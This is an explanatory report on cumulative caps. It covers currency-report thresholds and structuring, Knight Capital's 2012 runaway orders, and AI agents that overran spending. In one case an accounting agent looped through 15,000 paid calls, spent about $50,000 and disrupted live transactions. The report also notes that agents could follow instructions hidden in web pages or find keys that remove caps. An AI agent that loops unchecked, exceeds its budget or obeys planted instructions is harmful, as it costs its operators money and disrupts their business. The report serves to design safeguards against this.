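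The Treasury introduced the limit in 1972. In 1987 it added a requirement to combine transactions, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. If a bank knows that several transactions on one business day are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one, even if they are at different branches. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately. Three $4,000 cash deposits by one person on the same business day therefore lead to a report on $12,000.

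The rule catches splitting within a day but not across days. Someone can deposit $9,000 on each of ten business days, $90,000 in total, without triggering a currency report. The rule also doesn't combine deposits at unrelated banks. A longer window would catch more splitting, but ordinary cash sales would then push many more shops and restaurants over the threshold.

Congress dealt with the gap by making the splitting a crime, called structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's copy of the section. It rises to ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The money does not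 have to come from crime. The law firm Combs Waterkotte explains that the offence lies in the intent to avoid the report, and that the government may also take the money.

A counter can't measure purpose. A café that deposits $9,000 after a good day and a drug dealer who deposits $9,000 to avoid a report produce the same entry in the bank's records. The bank has to look at the pattern and decide whether to file a suspicious activity report, which includes a written account of what seemed wrong. GAO found that financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

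Law enforcement officials told GAO that the known threshold helps them because criminals who avoid the currency report have to behave oddly, which prompts a suspicious activity report. From 2019 to 2022, agencies accessed structuring reports through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year. Publishing a threshold can therefore be useful if someone watches for activity just beneath it. Homeland Security investigators opposed raising the threshold, saying that it would become harder to prove a suspect knew about it.

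### How much the cash reports help

Institutions filed 12.9 million currency reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. They filed about 21.5 million in 2025, according to a letter from two senior House Republicans summarised in Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026). Inflation probably explains some of the growth. Ten thousand dollars in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, so the unchanged $10,000 threshold has become much stricter. GAO calculates that if the threshold had risen with inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

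Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of the 167 million reports from 2014 to 2023 through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems. In 2023, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports through the portal and these systems combined. Both figures are imprecise, because opening a page can count as access even if nobody reads the report, and investigators can see some details in search results without opening the report.

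In GAO's survey of the agencies, an estimated 91% called currency reports important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. The tax authority's criminal investigators, among the few who keep track, traced about 35 new cases a year to currency reports. That is a low yield from some 20 million reports, although most investigators use them to follow up on people they already suspect.

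FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, or roughly $71 million for all reports filed in 2023. Several banks and credit unions told GAO the true cost was between $10 and $81 per report, which would put the total at $209 million to $1.7 billion. This wide range makes it hard to say whether the system is worth its cost, and few agencies record what the reports achieve.

Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports in 2023. Agencies accessed about 2.2% of reports below $50,000 and 3.4% of those above, which is not a large difference. Because small reports are so numerous, a $20,000 threshold would remove over half of the reports that agencies access. GAO also suggested exempting more low-risk businesses, and several law enforcement agencies supported that for well-established restaurants and petrol stations.

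### What the threshold does to small depositors

Bank staff told GAO that some customers who dislike giving personal details cancel a large cash transaction or split it into smaller ones. A customer who does this for privacy may be committing a federal crime, and the bank then has to file a suspicious activity report, which contains more about them than the currency report would have. If the customer had deposited $12,000 at once, the bank would have filed a routine currency report that investigators would probably never open.

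The duty to combine transactions also affects people who never reach the threshold. One large bank collects the details of anyone who handles $500 or more in cash, in case later transactions bring the day's total above $10,000. An employee who regularly takes a shop's cash to the bank may have to identify themselves repeatedly. Privacy groups worry that such records amount to surveillance of lawful activity and drive some people away from banks. In a 2021 government survey, wanting more privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account.

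FinCEN has tried a much lower threshold near the Mexican border. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. Six months later it raised the threshold to $1,000 and extended the order to whole counties, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025) and *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. FinCEN said the increase was meant to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses". By September 2026, an order covered certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico, again for cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026).

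The national threshold, by contrast, may rise. An amendment to a House bill, Loudermilk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise it to $30,000 and update it every five years. A House committee sent the bill, *H. R. 1799* (2026), to the full House in March 2026 with an amendment. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury might raise the threshold itself, though its pending rule proposal did not include the change. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury was still considering an increase in September and might take into account how long a bank had known the customer.

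A $30,000 threshold would spare most small depositors from reports, but it would also make splitting less conspicuous. Someone could deposit $100,000 in cash over four business days, instead of ten, without a currency report. Raising the threshold only for long-standing customers would limit this benefit to people whose habits the bank already knows, though it would also make old accounts more attractive to money launderers.

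### When thieves remove the limit

Criminals who can change a cap do not need to split their transactions to stay under it. In May 2013 the US Justice Department announced charges over two thefts in which intruders broke into the systems of prepaid debit card processors and removed the cards' withdrawal limits. In December 2012, accomplices with copies of the cards made more than 4,500 cash-machine withdrawals in about 20 countries and stole about $5 million. In February 2013 they made about 36,000 withdrawals in 24 countries and stole about $40 million in roughly ten hours.

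The average withdrawal in both thefts was about $1,100, so checking each withdrawal on its own would have found little wrong. The rate was abnormal, at about one withdrawal a second in the second theft, but the intruders controlled the systems that held the limits. A bank that kept its own running total for all its prepaid cards, on separate computers, could have halted the withdrawals even after the card limits were gone.

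## Knight Capital, 2012: a position limit that was not connected to the orders

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. US rules already required brokers to have a limit that would stop such orders.

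### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. For example, it might split a parent order for 1,000 shares into five child orders of 200 shares each.

An old function in the router, called Power Peg, originally had its own cumulative cap. It counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes these events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

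In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

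The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for a total of 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each order would have flagged few of them. The problem was the number of trades, about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

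Knight had a per-action check that limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best market price. The check didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed any number of repeated orders within that price range.

### What the Market Access Rule required

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and it was fully in force by the end of 2011. It covers brokers that trade directly on exchanges, for themselves or for customers. A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. Its systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed either threshold, before the order reaches an exchange. The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, so customers can't raise their own limits.

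In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, the SEC gave an example much like what later happened at Knight. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

For this reason, brokers must count orders when they send them, before knowing which ones will execute. This works like a reservation in an agent's budget. But traders using some strategies cancel most of their orders, and counting each one in full would block a lot of legitimate trading. The SEC therefore lets brokers count an open order at less than full value if a risk model shows it is unlikely to execute.

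Suppose a broker's orders normally execute 5% of the time, so it counts only 5% of their value toward its cap. A $10 million cap then allows $200 million of open orders. If a malfunction causes all of them to execute, the position will be 20 times the cap. The SEC tells brokers to keep checking their models, but a model based on ordinary days could still be badly wrong in the first minutes of a malfunction.

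A broker may also divide a customer's limit among exchanges, as long as the parts don't add up to more than the whole. If the broker divides a $1 million limit equally among five exchanges, each gets $200,000. The broker can't move an unused part of the limit from one exchange to another, so a customer who wants to buy $300,000 of stock on one exchange may be blocked even when most of the $1 million is unused. A single count for all exchanges would avoid this, but the broker would have to check every order against that one count.

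The rule lets the broker set each threshold. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff wrote that a broker should be ready to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure.

### The limit on the 33 Account

The unwanted trades collected in the 33 Account, where Knight held trades that it couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which adds the value of the shares a firm holds to the value of the shares it has sold without owning. A net position subtracts one from the other. Gross was the better measure here because Knight ended with a gross position of about $6.65 billion but a net position of only about $350 million.

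However, staff had to enforce the limit themselves, an arrangement weaker than even a soft cap. They watched positions on a tool called PMON, which showed trades only after they had happened. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know that this account's limit was $2 million. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. But the 33 Account held positions from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly work out where this one came from.

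Elsewhere in the firm, one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. Knight had also reviewed its controls when the Market Access Rule came into force and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, that review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

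In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### What each minute cost

The $460 million loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, ten minutes spent looking for the cause would have cost about $100 million. This is only an average, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

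The gross position grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The table shows the estimated effect of automatic caps at different levels, assuming that the position grew steadily and that the loss was always about 7% of the gross position, as it was at the end.

| Cap on gross position | Time until the cap stops trading | Estimated loss |
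| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The estimates for the lower caps are probably too high, because smaller positions move prices less. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

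A hard cap of $2 million might have been too low for a firm that handled about a tenth of US stock trading. Knight had little reason to find out, because going over the limit didn't interrupt trading. But the level of the limit mattered much less than its lack of connection to the orders, since a cap 100 times higher would still have prevented about 97% of the loss.

Linking the 33 Account to the router would not have stopped the orders instantly, because trades reached the account only after they had executed. With a five-second lag, Knight would have added about $12 million to its position before the orders stopped. A check at the router's exit could have acted sooner by comparing the shares going out with the shares customers had ordered, and blocking further child orders once a parent order was complete. The SEC noted that Knight had no such control.

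### Why the warning emails did not help

Knight could have found the fault before it lost any money. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Orders for pre-market trading triggered these emails, and were separate from the 212 orders that caused the loss.

Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. The wording probably made them easier to overlook, since Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

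A clearer warning might have led someone to investigate sooner, but that person would still have had to decide what to do. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because the flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. An automatic cap would have stopped the orders before anyone knew the cause.

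### When a hard stop causes losses

Stopping trading suddenly can also be expensive. Many trades come in pairs, with one side protecting against losses on the other. For example, a firm might buy $50 million of shares and sell $50 million of index futures, which gain value for the seller when the market falls. If a cap stops the firm after it has bought all the shares but sold only $10 million of futures, $40 million of the shares are unprotected. A 2% fall in the market would then cost the firm about $800,000.

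Stopping a firm's trading can also harm other traders, particularly if many of them rely on that firm to buy and sell. The October 2013 Risk.net article *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported that industry experts thought regulators' efforts to shut down faulty trading programs could backfire.

A kill switch disables all trading by a firm or group of firms. Experts at an SEC meeting two months after the Knight loss almost all supported the idea, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012), but some wanted a person to decide when to trigger it. Lou Steinberg, the chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, warned that automatic switches "carry more potential harm than manual ones", because they can malfunction like any other software. That is a good reason to test them, but a manual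 switch alone would be a poor defence against a fault like Knight's, where the orders continued for about 45 minutes even though senior staff saw the position growing at the open.

Brokers can avoid some of the harm by blocking only orders that add risk. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade body, describes kill switches that still let a firm reduce its risk. With such a switch, the firm in the example above could still sell the remaining $40 million of futures. FIA treats kill switches as a last resort. It also recommends that exchanges make cancelling a firm's open orders optional when its connection fails, because cancelling them can increase risk.

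But the software has to recognise which orders reduce risk. A simple cap on gross positions would count the $40 million futures sale as extra exposure and block it. Recognising a hedge is even harder if the firm buys the shares through one broker and sells the futures through another, because each broker sees only half of the trade. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2012) reported that sometimes no single firm, exchange or clearinghouse could see a trading firm's total exposure. AI agents that share a risk limit need a common count of their total exposure for the same reason.

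The Market Access Rule requires brokers to reject orders above the threshold, but it doesn't require them to close existing positions. The SEC also suggested early warnings as a broker approaches its threshold. A firm warned at 80% of its limit may have time to complete its hedges before the hard cap takes effect.

Checks before each trade also take time, which matters to firms that compete on speed. The Chicago Fed interviewed trading firms and found that most of those that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to make them faster. Yet two thirds of the firms that traded with their own money, and every exchange, had experienced at least one out-of-control trading program. One exchange said it could detect such a program if the program moved prices sharply, but not if it built up a position slowly. A cumulative position cap would also catch the slow build-up if it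 covered all of the firm's trades.

### Penalties and changes since

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The firm had lost about that much every 70 seconds, on average, during the malfunction. The loss led to a takeover by Knight's rival Getco, according to a news report quoted in Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014). By then, the exchange operator Nasdaq was planning to cut off members automatically when they breached pre-set limits.

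Brokers now have thresholds, but some manage them badly. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, criticised firms for setting thresholds that were unreasonable for their business. Some also raised limits during the day without proper approval or didn't make sure that temporary increases were reversed. If a broker raises a $10 million limit to $50 million for one large order and forgets to lower it, the next malfunction can do five times as much damage. FINRA also found firms that relied on separate controls without considering a customer's total activity across them.

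Many brokers also use "soft blocks", which hold a suspicious order until a trader releases it. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released each order and that a supervisor review their reasons. Otherwise, traders can start releasing everything out of habit. In 2026 the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) $85,000 over weak controls at the firm and its predecessor, Cowen. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* dates the problems from November 2021 to April 2026. One problem, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, was that the firm had no system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. The fines for this and a similar matter totaled $225,000.

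The Market Access Rule may soon change slightly. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, which protects the best quoted prices from trades at worse prices elsewhere. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) gives 17 August as the deadline for comments. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that the proposal includes matching amendments to the Market Access Rule, because that rule refers to Rule 611. The reference is in an exception for brokers that forward orders between exchanges. The duty to set credit and capital thresholds doesn't depend on the reference, so that duty should remain.

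## Runaway agents and hard spending caps

A failure made public in September 2026 resembles Knight's, except that the faulty software was an AI agent and it was buying computing instead of shares. A financial-services company was using the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the entry, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security firm, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, brought it to wider notice, and Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts the details.

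The calls cost about $3.33 each, and the agent made roughly 250 a minute, so it was spending about $833 a minute. A hard cap of $500 an hour would have stopped it after 150 calls, or 36 seconds. But if nobody fixed the fault and the agent started again every hour, it could still spend $12,000 in a day. An hourly cap therefore also needs a daily cap, or a rule that the agent stays off until a person restarts it. The right hourly cap depends on how much the agent spends in a busy hour of normal work, such as at the end of the month.

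A spending cap would have given the ledger less protection. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, and 150 attempts may be enough to disrupt some transactions. Churchill recommends letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies.

### A catalogue of overruns

Smaller overruns of this kind are well documented. Khan, whose *Token Budgets* supplied the earlier example of three simultaneous calls, also catalogued 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in 21 open-source projects that developers use to build or run agents. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and either offered a budget setting or had a public complaint about runaway costs.

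Khan searched the projects' issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These are the 63 incidents, 28 cases where maintainers acknowledged a gap in their cost controls, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involved costs that the software failed to show properly. The rest involved prompts that kept growing (13), growth in stored data (13), the lack of any budget feature (12), tasks that spread among sub-agents (11), costly images or other media (6) and settings that the software silently dropped (6). These counts are rough. When a second person sorted the entries by cause, agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

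The losses were mostly far below $50,000. One user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spent $235 in four days, and the most expensive incident cost about $2,150. Public issue trackers probably understate the worst cases, because they leave out closed-source products and incidents that companies record only internally.

The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for them specifically. In a separate sample of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without cost-related keywords, 12 had issues that seemed to qualify. Khan found no case in which a control prevented an overrun before any user had paid, but people rarely file bug reports when a control works and they avoid a charge.

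### Why the existing limits failed

Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps an agent may take, and developers sometimes rely on that limit to control costs. It is a poor substitute for a spending cap because steps differ in price. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each step and resends the whole history every time. Fifty steps use 2.55 million input tokens, and 100 steps use 10.1 million. At $5 per million, doubling the step limit raises the cost from about $13 to about $50.

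Images can make the difference even larger. In one incident in Khan's catalogue, a single image, converted to text, exceeded the model's context limit 31 times over. In another, a program that summarised an agent's activity sent up to 2 million tokens in one call.

Some limits existed but didn't work where they were needed. One project's token limiter didn't run on each pass through the agent's loop, much as Knight's position limit wasn't connected to its orders. A limit can also be too tight. A multi-agent example in the documentation of Pydantic AI, another framework, failed because it exceeded the framework's default token limit.

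Khan reproduced a retry loop from the catalogue, set a cap of two cents, and ran the loop 30 times under each of five existing controls. Three of the controls limited steps or turns. The other two, a cost-tracking callback and the LiteLLM proxy, measured dollars but updated the total only after each call returned. All five let spending exceed the cap in every run. In a similar test with a cap of about half a cent, spending under a step limit reached 1,395% of the cap in the worst case.

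These caps are so small that one call can use a large part of the budget, so the percentages make controls that check after each call look worse than they would in normal use. If the accounting agent made its calls one at a time, a $500 cap that updated after each call would overshoot by at most about $3.33. Parallel calls are a more serious problem. A step limit is worse whether calls run one at a time or in parallel, because the same number of steps can cost different amounts.

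### What the proposed fix guarantees

Khan's software reserves each call's estimated maximum cost in advance. It also prevents bookkeeping mistakes with a feature of the Rust programming language that stops code from compiling if it copies a budget or uses one again after splitting it between two sub-agents. For example, once a program splits a $10 budget into $6 for one sub-agent and $4 for another, it can't also spend from the original $10.

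Spending is guaranteed to stay under the cap only if the estimate is never too low, the provider respects the output limit and reports usage correctly, and prices do not change during the session.

In the retry-loop test, none of the 30 runs with Khan's software exceeded the cap. Another 160 runs, with different settings for the randomness of the model's output, produced no overspending and no false blocks. The compiler also rejected all nine small programs that Khan wrote to break the bookkeeping rules.

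For a single agent, however, a four-line Python counter did just as well with the same cost estimates. The estimates matter more than the language. A Python version with cruder estimates reached 168% of the cap with Anthropic's model and 153% with one hosted by Groq. Rust's advantage is that it protects developers who forget to lock a shared balance. Most of the projects in the catalogue can't use that protection, since none of the 21 is written in Rust. It also works only within one running program, so a company that runs agents on several machines still needs a shared tally.

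### Where to put the cap

A developer can cap spending per request, per task, per day or across the whole organisation. The table shows how an example cap at each level would affect the accounting agent, assuming the running total of spending is always up to date.

| Cap | Calls before it stops the agent | Time | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 per request | Never stops it | – | Any number of cheaper calls |
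| $50 per task | 15 | 4 seconds | Failed tasks that restart with a new budget |
| $500 per day | 150 | 36 seconds | Waste that continues every day below the cap |
| $10,000 per month for the organisation | 3,000 | 12 minutes | One agent using up everybody's budget |

A request cap still protects against a single huge prompt or answer, and the model provider can enforce it on its own servers, but it doesn't limit retries. A task cap limits them only if they draw on the original task's budget. If a scheduler restarts the failed task with a new $50 budget each time, a thousand restarts can cost $50,000.

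The question of who shares a budget applies to users as well as sub-agents. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway through which a company's developers share access to Claude models. An administrator can set a limit for a group, such as $100 a day for contractors, but the limit applies to each member separately, so 40 contractors could spend a total of $4,000 a day.

A cap on the organisation's total closes that gap but stops every team once one agent has used it up, so it works best as a backstop to smaller caps. OpenAI's *Spend limits* lets customers combine monthly limits on individual projects with one on the organisation, so a runaway agent normally reaches its project's limit first and the other projects can continue.

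### How quickly the providers act

A cap can only act on costs the provider has already counted. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can take up to 24 hours to update its billing data. AWS Budgets, its older tool for alerts and automatic responses, relies on that data. At the accounting agent's pace, the entire $50,000 would be spent before the tool registered any of it.

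Attackers stole a three-person agency's AWS access keys and used them to call Claude models. The agency's normal bill was $10 to $15 a month, but it was charged $14,000 for one day. It had built a chatbot that used a cheap model, but its keys gave access to every model.

Khan recommends AWS's budget actions as a stronger safeguard than a cap in the customer's own code. The actions are stronger only if they trigger in time, and according to InfoQ, a burst of calls can run for hours before they do. AWS records calls within minutes, so a customer can set alerts on calls instead of costs. Blocking expensive models in advance is faster still, because the first call to them fails.

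AWS has since added a hard cap. According to its 16 September announcement, quoted in Willison's *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026), a project that reaches its monthly limit "is paused for that month". AWS initially released the new service to only a limited number of customers.

Google Cloud launched its spend caps in July 2026. At $833 a minute, the ten-minute delay Google states for its Gemini models would cost over $8,000. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a much larger overrun. An attacker used a forgotten key to send more than 60,000 requests overnight, and the bill reached about 13 times a $1,400 spending cap. A ten-minute delay could explain that only if the attacker was spending about $1,700 a minute.

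OpenAI offers spending alerts and hard limits. The customer has to switch on the hard limit. Once spending reaches it, the service refuses requests until the next month or until someone raises the limit. OpenAI warns that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit but doesn't give a maximum for the excess.

OpenAI customers have had to keep track of what their spending limits do. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a monthly project cap that was supposed to reject further requests once it was reached. According to documentation quoted in a later post in the OpenAI forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, requests over a project's budget would still go through. Customers who set a cap under the earlier description and didn't check again might have believed it would still block requests.

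Anthropic automatically caps most customers' monthly spending. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and customers can set lower limits. Large customers with custom terms have no monthly cap. A limit that a customer sets on its default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, but the organisation's limit does cover those sessions.

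Anthropic's gateway adds the cost of each response to the developer's total as soon as the response ends, so the total lags by about one call. It also charges for requests that a developer cancels partway through. If the gateway can't reach its database, it lets requests through by default. An administrator can set it to block them instead, but then a database fault stops everyone's work.

| Control | At the limit | Delay |
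| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI spend alert | Warns | No figure published |
| OpenAI hard limit | Refuses requests | Slight overshoot, no figure published |
| Anthropic gateway | Warns at 75% and 95%, then refuses requests | About one response |
| AWS Budgets | Warns or triggers an action | Up to 24 hours |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Warns, then pauses the service | About ten minutes for Gemini models |

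Rate limits slow a runaway agent's spending until a cap stops it. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 2 million new input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute for its Opus 5.5 model. At $5 and $25 per million, its gateway's default prices for unknown models, an agent could spend $20 a minute and reach the tier's $500 monthly cap in 25 minutes. On the highest standard tier, it could spend $100 a minute and reach the $200,000 cap in about 33 hours. That is long enough for someone to notice, but the loss could bankrupt a small company by then.

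Anthropic also has a "ramp limit", which restricts how quickly usage can grow from its recent peak. An agent that suddenly starts making hundreds of calls a minute may reach this limit well before the ordinary rate limit. A legitimate job that starts all its work at once may also reach it early, and Anthropic advises customers to start such jobs slowly.

According to Mandiant, criminals register accounts automatically and pool them to avoid billing constraints, which gets around limits on each account. Anthropic gives new organisations lower limits at first, partly to prevent fraud, and this makes each extra account less useful.

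Anyone with an administrator's key can delete an organisation's hard limit with one command, according to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*. An agent doesn't need that key to call models, but it may find it if the company stores it in the same place as the agent's own key.

### Should hard caps be the default?

Willison, a software developer and blogger, argues that services that charge by usage should cut customers off at a set amount by default. Coding agents have made it easy for people to create programs that spend money, sometimes without understanding how the charges work. A warning doesn't help if it arrives while the owner is asleep. Willison suggests a prominent checkbox for customers who want to remove the cap and accept the charges.

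The main objection to a hard cap is that it can take a working service offline. A shop whose website suddenly becomes popular could reach its cap on its busiest day of the year. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more.

Whether a hard spending cap is worthwhile depends on what an outage costs. Suppose a cap takes a service offline for ten hours, at $300 an hour, before someone raises the limit. The outage costs $3,000 whether the spending was legitimate or not. If a runaway agent would have cost a further $10,000, the cap is worthwhile if runaways account for more than 30% of the times it is reached. For a hobby project, an outage costs almost nothing, so the cap is worthwhile even if most of the spending it blocks is legitimate. For a shop that loses $5,000 an hour when its website is down, the same outage would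 cost $50,000, so an alert to someone on call would be better.

The length of the outage therefore matters as much as the level of the cap. Many of these limits reset monthly, so a company that reaches one on the 10th could be offline for about three weeks if nobody has the authority to raise it. Anthropic gives administrators of its enterprise plan a queue of members' requests for higher limits. This shortens the outage if someone checks the queue, but approving every request would defeat the purpose of the cap.

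A company can also avoid much of the conflict by putting experimental agents in one project with a low hard cap and the customer-facing service in another with a high one. A fault in an experiment then can't take the service offline. This doesn't help when the runaway agent is part of the customer-facing service, or when an attacker uses up that service's budget.

The case for making a hard cap the default is strongest for people who never open the settings page. Cloud customers may be as unlikely to change a default as holders of contactless cards are. A business that would lose a lot from an outage is more likely to read the settings and opt out. Many services apply a hard cap only if the customer opts in. The French AI company Mistral sets no monthly cap on workspaces by default, according to its *Manage Workspace usage and limits*, and OpenAI's hard limit is off until the customer enables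 it.

### Agents that buy things

A model provider can cap its own charges because it records every call. But a shopping agent may buy from dozens of sellers, none of whom know what it has spent elsewhere, so whoever holds the money, usually a card issuer or a wallet service, has to track the total.

ATXP, a payment service that Khan discusses, enforces the limit between the agent and the seller. When the agent's wallet is empty, the service rejects further requests and returns the standard web code for "payment required". Unlike a budget written into the agent's instructions, this limit still holds if the agent misreads its task or follows instructions hidden in a web page.

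An agent can lose no more than the balance of a prepaid wallet, as long as nothing refills it. If the wallet holds $300 and adds another $300 from the owner's bank account whenever the balance falls below $50, the agent's total spending has no cap. The top-ups need their own limit, such as one a week.

Budgets over several periods, as in the AESP payment protocol, also limit steady spending. An agent with a daily budget of $200 and a weekly budget of $500 can make an occasional large purchase but cannot spend $200 every day.

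If a consumer gives an agent a saved credit card, the only hard cap on spending may be the card's credit limit, which could be $10,000. The contactless counter doesn't help, because it covers only taps at shop terminals. The bank's velocity rules may stop a sudden burst of purchases, but the bank sets them to detect thieves, so they may miss an agent that buys too much from the owner's usual shops. A separate card with a low limit is safer, provided the agent can't pay from other accounts.

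The amount charged to a card today may be less than what the agent has agreed to pay. An agent with a $300 monthly cap could sign up for 15 subscriptions at $20 a month and stay within it. If each has a minimum term of a year, the owner owes $3,600. To prevent this, the wallet or card issuer would have to count the full commitment against the budget at the start, but an ordinary card payment shows only the first $20.

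## Fifty purchasing agents and one shared risk limit

A spending cap on each agent does little to limit a company's losses if all its agents react to the same event. Mohammadi simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. An agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and a rate cap limits how often it can buy. The company is willing to lose up to $250,000 in a trading day on orders that it can't fully reverse. On a normal day the agents stay within this limit, but then a supplier's price alert gives every agent a good reason to buy immediately.

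Mohammadi's remedy is an irreversibility budget shared by all the agents. It caps the cumulative losses that would remain after the company had cancelled, returned or recovered whatever it could. *The Controllability Trap* had already used the name for its budgets for military agents. In that paper, eight drones have budgets of 5 each and the whole formation has 25, so five drones that use up their own budgets also exhaust the formation's.

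The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. Normally each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order in each step, so the fleet proposes about one order every 40 steps. For 50 steps after the alert, the chance rises to 5%, or 2.5 orders per step across the fleet. On an average day, the agents propose about 24 routine orders and 125 during the burst.

### What an order takes from the budget

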